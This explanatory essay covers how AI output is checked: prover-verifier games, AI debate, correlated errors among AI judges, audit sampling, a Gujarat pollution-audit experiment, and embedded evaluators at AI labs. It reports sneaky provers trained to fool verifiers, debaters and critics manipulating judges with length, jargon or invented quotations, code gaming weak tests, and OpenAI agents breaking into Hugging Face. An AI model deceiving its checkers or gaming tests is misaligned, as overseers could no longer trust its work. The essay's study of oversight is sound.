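Suppose it takes $10 of a developer's time to check a review comment, a real bug costs $100 if nobody catches it, and a false alarm leads to needless changes that cost another $15. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 22% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only $20, the chance has to be above 71%.

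False alarms also matter because developers can switch off a noisy reviewer. If a reviewer finds 80% of bugs but half the team ignores it, the team catches only 40%, fewer than with a reviewer that finds 60% and that everyone reads. The AI agent that checks legal citations faces the same problem. OpenAI sets the automated checks it uses during training to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no developer has to read their comments.

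Trębacz and colleagues also argue that finding a flaw can take less computation than writing the code. Writing a correct change often means searching through many possibilities, while one counterexample is enough to show that a change is wrong. In their test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. But an earlier AI reviewer had found those bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out bugs that AI reviewers tend to miss. It also doesn't show that confirming code has no bugs takes little computation.

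With less computation, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. In use, it comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent writes alone. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written changes. Part of the gap may exist because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, but authors may also know less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

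### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train the model that produces the answers to write ones that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them.

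They then trained it through a *prover–verifier game*. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The large model, the prover, is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In the "helpful" role these solutions must actually be correct, and in the "sneaky" role they must be wrong. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from both roles.

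Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People given 45 seconds also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the game used no human ratings. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax." *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

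The game also worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. One model solved the problem, and another, the translator, rewrote the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, so someone still has to catch them. Both methods need training problems with known answers, which are scarce for legal or medical advice.

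### Debates before a judge

In a *debate*, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do in court. The judge then only has to follow the argument about a mistake, which should be easier than finding it.

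*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the latest study with people, found a modest benefit from debate. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was highest for weighted group votes, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit extended to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

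Most AI judges did not see a comparable gain from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to name the culprit in detective stories after reading two AI debaters' arguments. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was right or wrong. No single technique had a clear effect. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical ones may work less well.

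*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps an AI judge, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique, much like people with automation bias. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so further rounds of argument used more computation for little gain.

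Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

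But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it won almost every time by writing more. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The researchers tested only mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong. They expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions.

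### Checkers with the same blind spots

Many AI models learn from much of the same text, so a model that checks an answer may make the same mistake as the one that wrote it. This also applies when AI models peer-review AI-written papers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

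Suppose an AI checker works out its own answer and approves an output if the two match, and that it also answers wrongly on half of the questions the producer got wrong. If it chooses randomly among three wrong options in those cases, it approves 17% of the producer's wrong answers. If it chooses the same wrong option as the producer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30%.

Adding more AI judges may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions on which Jev, one of the models Demir tested on legal citations, was confidently wrong. A jury of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. This agreement could also mean some reference answers were mistaken, but none of the juries in the study clearly outperformed its best member.

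The value of a second check depends on the correlation between the two checkers' misses, written ρ. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, then

**share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**

The table assumes that each checker misses 20% of errors, that a second check costs $10, and that each missed error costs $500.

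| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 100 errors | Extra errors the second check catches | Error rate at which the second check pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | never |

Each equal increase in the correlation ρ reduces the number of extra errors caught by the same amount. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates aren't values of ρ, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. Developers would have to measure ρ for their own producer and checkers.

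Correlated checks can still be worth running if they are cheap. A second check that costs 50 cents and has a correlation of 0.75 with the first pays for itself when more than 2.5% of outputs contain an error. The greater danger is that people relax because the AI has already checked. Suppose an AI and a careful reviewer each catch 80% of errors, but the reviewer starts to skim after every clean AI review and catches only 20% of what is left. Even if their misses are unrelated, together they miss 16 errors in 100, compared with 20 for the careful reviewer alone.

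### Different models, tests and human samples

Defenders of AI checking reply that developers can choose checkers that fail in different ways. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. In panels of identical AI judges, minorities that were right gave in to the majority more often than minorities that were wrong, but in mixed panels the wrong minorities gave in more often.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee this kind of variety. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to flag solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4% and Claude 25.8%, and they mostly agreed on which ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. The study used a majority vote to even out such differences. But the judges also missed shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve, and a vote can't fix that if a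 problem is too hard for all of them.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a stricter rule, under which a committee of different models accepts database code only if all of them approve it. This should let fewer errors through, particularly since about 60–65% of the best small AI judges' mistakes in *SLMJury* (2026) were accepting wrong answers. But if three judges each wrongly reject 10% of good code and their mistakes are unrelated, the committee rejects about 27% of it.

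Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, and *Vibe Coding on Trial* does this to check whether its committees were right. But the tests have to cover what matters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programs passed the raters' simple tests because training had rewarded passing such tests. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and make them hard to predict.

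People can check a random sample of what the AI checkers approve. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring each AI judge against known correct answers for each model it judges. If 1% of approved outputs contain a serious error, a careful audit of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or $25,000 at $100 an hour. The cost is the same whether the sample comes from 30,000 outputs or 30 million, so human review capacity doesn't have to grow with the volume of AI output.

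Auditors also miss errors, as the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT did even with 50 minutes per answer. Mixing in outputs with planted errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, shows how many they miss. But sampling works poorly for rare but disastrous errors. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, people would have to check about 300,000 of them.

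## Who chooses and pays the checker

A company that audits a sample of its AI's output usually picks and pays the auditors and decides whether to rehire them. This gives auditors who want more business a reason to please the company they are checking. Most financial audits and credit ratings work the same way. The clearest experiment on the effect of this incentive began in 2009 in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay the people who measure their pollution.

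### Paying $480 for an $800 audit

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off an auditor who files a false report. An audit firm may not keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

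In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. An auditor who did all the work at the usual price would have lost about $320, and many apparently skipped some of the measurements.

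Auditors reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were above the legal limit, but when independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show that the factory complied but not so low as to look suspicious.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

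| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About $480 on average | $900 |
| Independent re-measurement | Almost none | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Engineers from technical colleges repeated the measurements on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor came. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.

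Under the usual system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them, so better auditors can't explain the result.

The factories also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference.

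The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained above the limits. The pollution board keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limits. These factories had the most to fear from an honest audit, so the cuts depended on a regulator willing to act on the reports.

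### Why the package is hard to take apart

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-measurement, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, re-measurement would do little to deter auditors from being lenient, because a reputation for leniency would still bring them business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the audit.

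The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect. Reported pollution in the factories under the new system jumped when the bonus began in the second year, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The bonus can't be the whole explanation. An auditor who invented the readings would have saved about $520 in travel and laboratory costs, while the most accurate auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the least accurate. Reports had also improved in the first year, before the bonus began. Auditors probably feared that the board would drop them if the engineers caught them. Each visit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had an 89% chance of at least one recheck.

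### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

Gujarat adopted part of the package statewide. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by the organization that supported the experiment, reports that the board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until January 2015 for the court's permission. The board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which factory.

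The re-measurement had not started by 2019. J-PAL had announced, in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But four years later, 3ie found that officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending engineers back to the factories. Officials can't tell from a report whether the auditor made up a plausible measurement. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable." The researchers' 80% reduction therefore may not apply to the system that Gujarat has actually used.

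Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but made no changes. Neither had a system of outside auditors to build on, and their factories continued to certify their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's national government issued its own rules, which also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. Critics in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argue that the rules leave gaps in transparency and don't fully specify who holds which powers, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

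### METR's staff inside Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices, and the companies mostly choose these outsiders themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive this access.

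Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is unclear who pays for the METR team's time.

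A company's power to redact can greatly limit the evidence a reviewer publishes. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

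METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important evidence. It used that right to list, in general terms, what it could and could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable but harder for an outsider to give.

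Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year, when METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's pledge by promising the same level of access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit, Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

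This is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors but has not kept Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace.

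Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to the same committee and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

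In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. Apollo treats its right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work as an essential part of the agreement.

### Auditors by December 31

A White House accord will soon extend outside auditing to more companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by January 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

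The accord may change little at the two companies that already have evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
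| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Selected models and records for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed scope, for six people over four months | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo can explain the limits |
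| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Unclear | Unclear |

### What an evaluator risks by reporting a fault

Transluce refuses payment, which removes one reason to please the company it evaluates, but evaluators also need access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI will probably have seen the pilot report before it decides how much access to give for the next assessment, so Transluce could get less access if that report is harsh.

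An evaluator also has a reputation to protect. Suppose that reporting a serious fault raises its chance of losing access by 20 percentage points, and that it values the access at $2 million. Reporting the fault then costs it $400,000 on average. If it plays the fault down, and there is a 10% chance that this is exposed and does $3 million of damage to its reputation, the average cost is $300,000. A purely self-interested evaluator would therefore play the fault down. If a second evaluator's recheck raised the chance of exposure to 30%, playing it down would cost $900,000 on average, and reporting the fault would be the better choice.

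None of these agreements is known to reward evaluators for finding faults. Curl's old bounty did, and the ERROR program does for published papers. Some courts also award legal fees to lawyers who expose an opponent's invented citations. A bounty for AI evaluators would need someone other than the company to decide which faults count, since the company would save money by rejecting them.

The critic SE Gyges argued in September that METR cannot provide a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people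 under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

Removing money doesn't address the concern about friendship. Assigning evaluators at random might, but only if there were enough qualified people without such ties.

### The case for letting companies choose

Companies can give evaluators access that no outsider could otherwise get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the behavior arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo gains from this argument because it now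 does embedded evaluation, but the argument is sound about what final tests leave out.

Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, whereas Gujarat took three years to put reforms into effect after its pollution board approved them. A government that wanted to assign evaluators would first need a law, a list of qualified people and a way to protect trade secrets.

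Expertise is scarce too. Many engineering graduates can learn to sample a chimney, but few people can tell whether a model is hiding something during a test. Choosing evaluators at random from a large pool could mean getting one who doesn't know what to look for. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

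The Gujarat results also may not carry over to AI evaluators, since Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where hardly anyone read their reports. METR, Transluce and Apollo publish under their own names, and journalists and rival researchers read what they write. A lenient evaluator could lose the trust that makes companies want its approval.

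Still, Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they could lose their certificates and rules limited how long they could keep a client. The work of AI companies' evaluators is also much harder for outsiders to check than a pollution reading, particularly after redactions. Good people and good intentions may be enough for the first few assessments, but they are a weaker safeguard once six companies are hiring auditors to meet a deadline and can compare what different auditors would demand.

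### Borrowing the parts that fit

Companies could give up some control over who evaluates them and still keep their evaluators' expertise. They could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to pay evaluators it assigns from a short list of qualified groups. With only four or five groups on the list, a company would often get the one it would have picked anyway. But the group would depend on the outside body for its next job, and that change matters most for its incentives.

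Rechecking would need a different design from Gujarat's. An auditor who visits many factories can expect an inspector to follow up on at least one. But an evaluator that makes one large assessment a year has only a 20% chance of being rechecked that year if the outside body rechecks one in five. Rechecking part of every assessment would be better. A second group would get the same access as the first and repeat a random selection of its tests. This group would have to see the unredacted evidence, so the company would have to trust more people with its secrets.

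A truthful report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's pollution board could shut down a factory. At OpenAI, the full version of Transluce's report goes to a committee of the foundation's board, which is closer to the company than a regulator would be. The accord's board committees will be in a similar position.

### Insurers pay when they miss something

Unlike evaluators, liability insurers lose money when a customer's mistake harms someone. A health insurer, by contrast, keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Suppose a liability policy pays up to $1 million and there is a 4% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the expected annual cost is $40,000. If the insurer spends $10,000 on an inspection that leads the customer to fix problems causing half of that risk, it saves an expected $20,000 in claims, for a net gain of $10,000. This is one reason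 Catalini, Hui and Wu favor insurance as a way to pay for checking.

An insurer's loss on each policy is capped at the policy limit. If an error could do $100 million of damage, an insurer with a $1 million limit would bear only 1% of the loss and would have little reason to pay for the inspection that the damage justifies. Many customers may also rely on the same model, so a single fault could produce claims on a thousand policies at once and cost the insurer up to $1 billion.

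Insurers can avoid such losses without inspecting anything by refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The clauses took effect in January 2026. Some specialist cover exists. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Both assess a system before they insure it.

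These policies suit a tool with a narrow job and a measurable error rate, such as a customer-service chatbot, because the insurer can test it and estimate the likely claims. The most capable models are harder to insure this way because their worst failures may have no precedent on which to base a premium, and an insurer's inspectors would need the same access that METR and Transluce had to negotiate.
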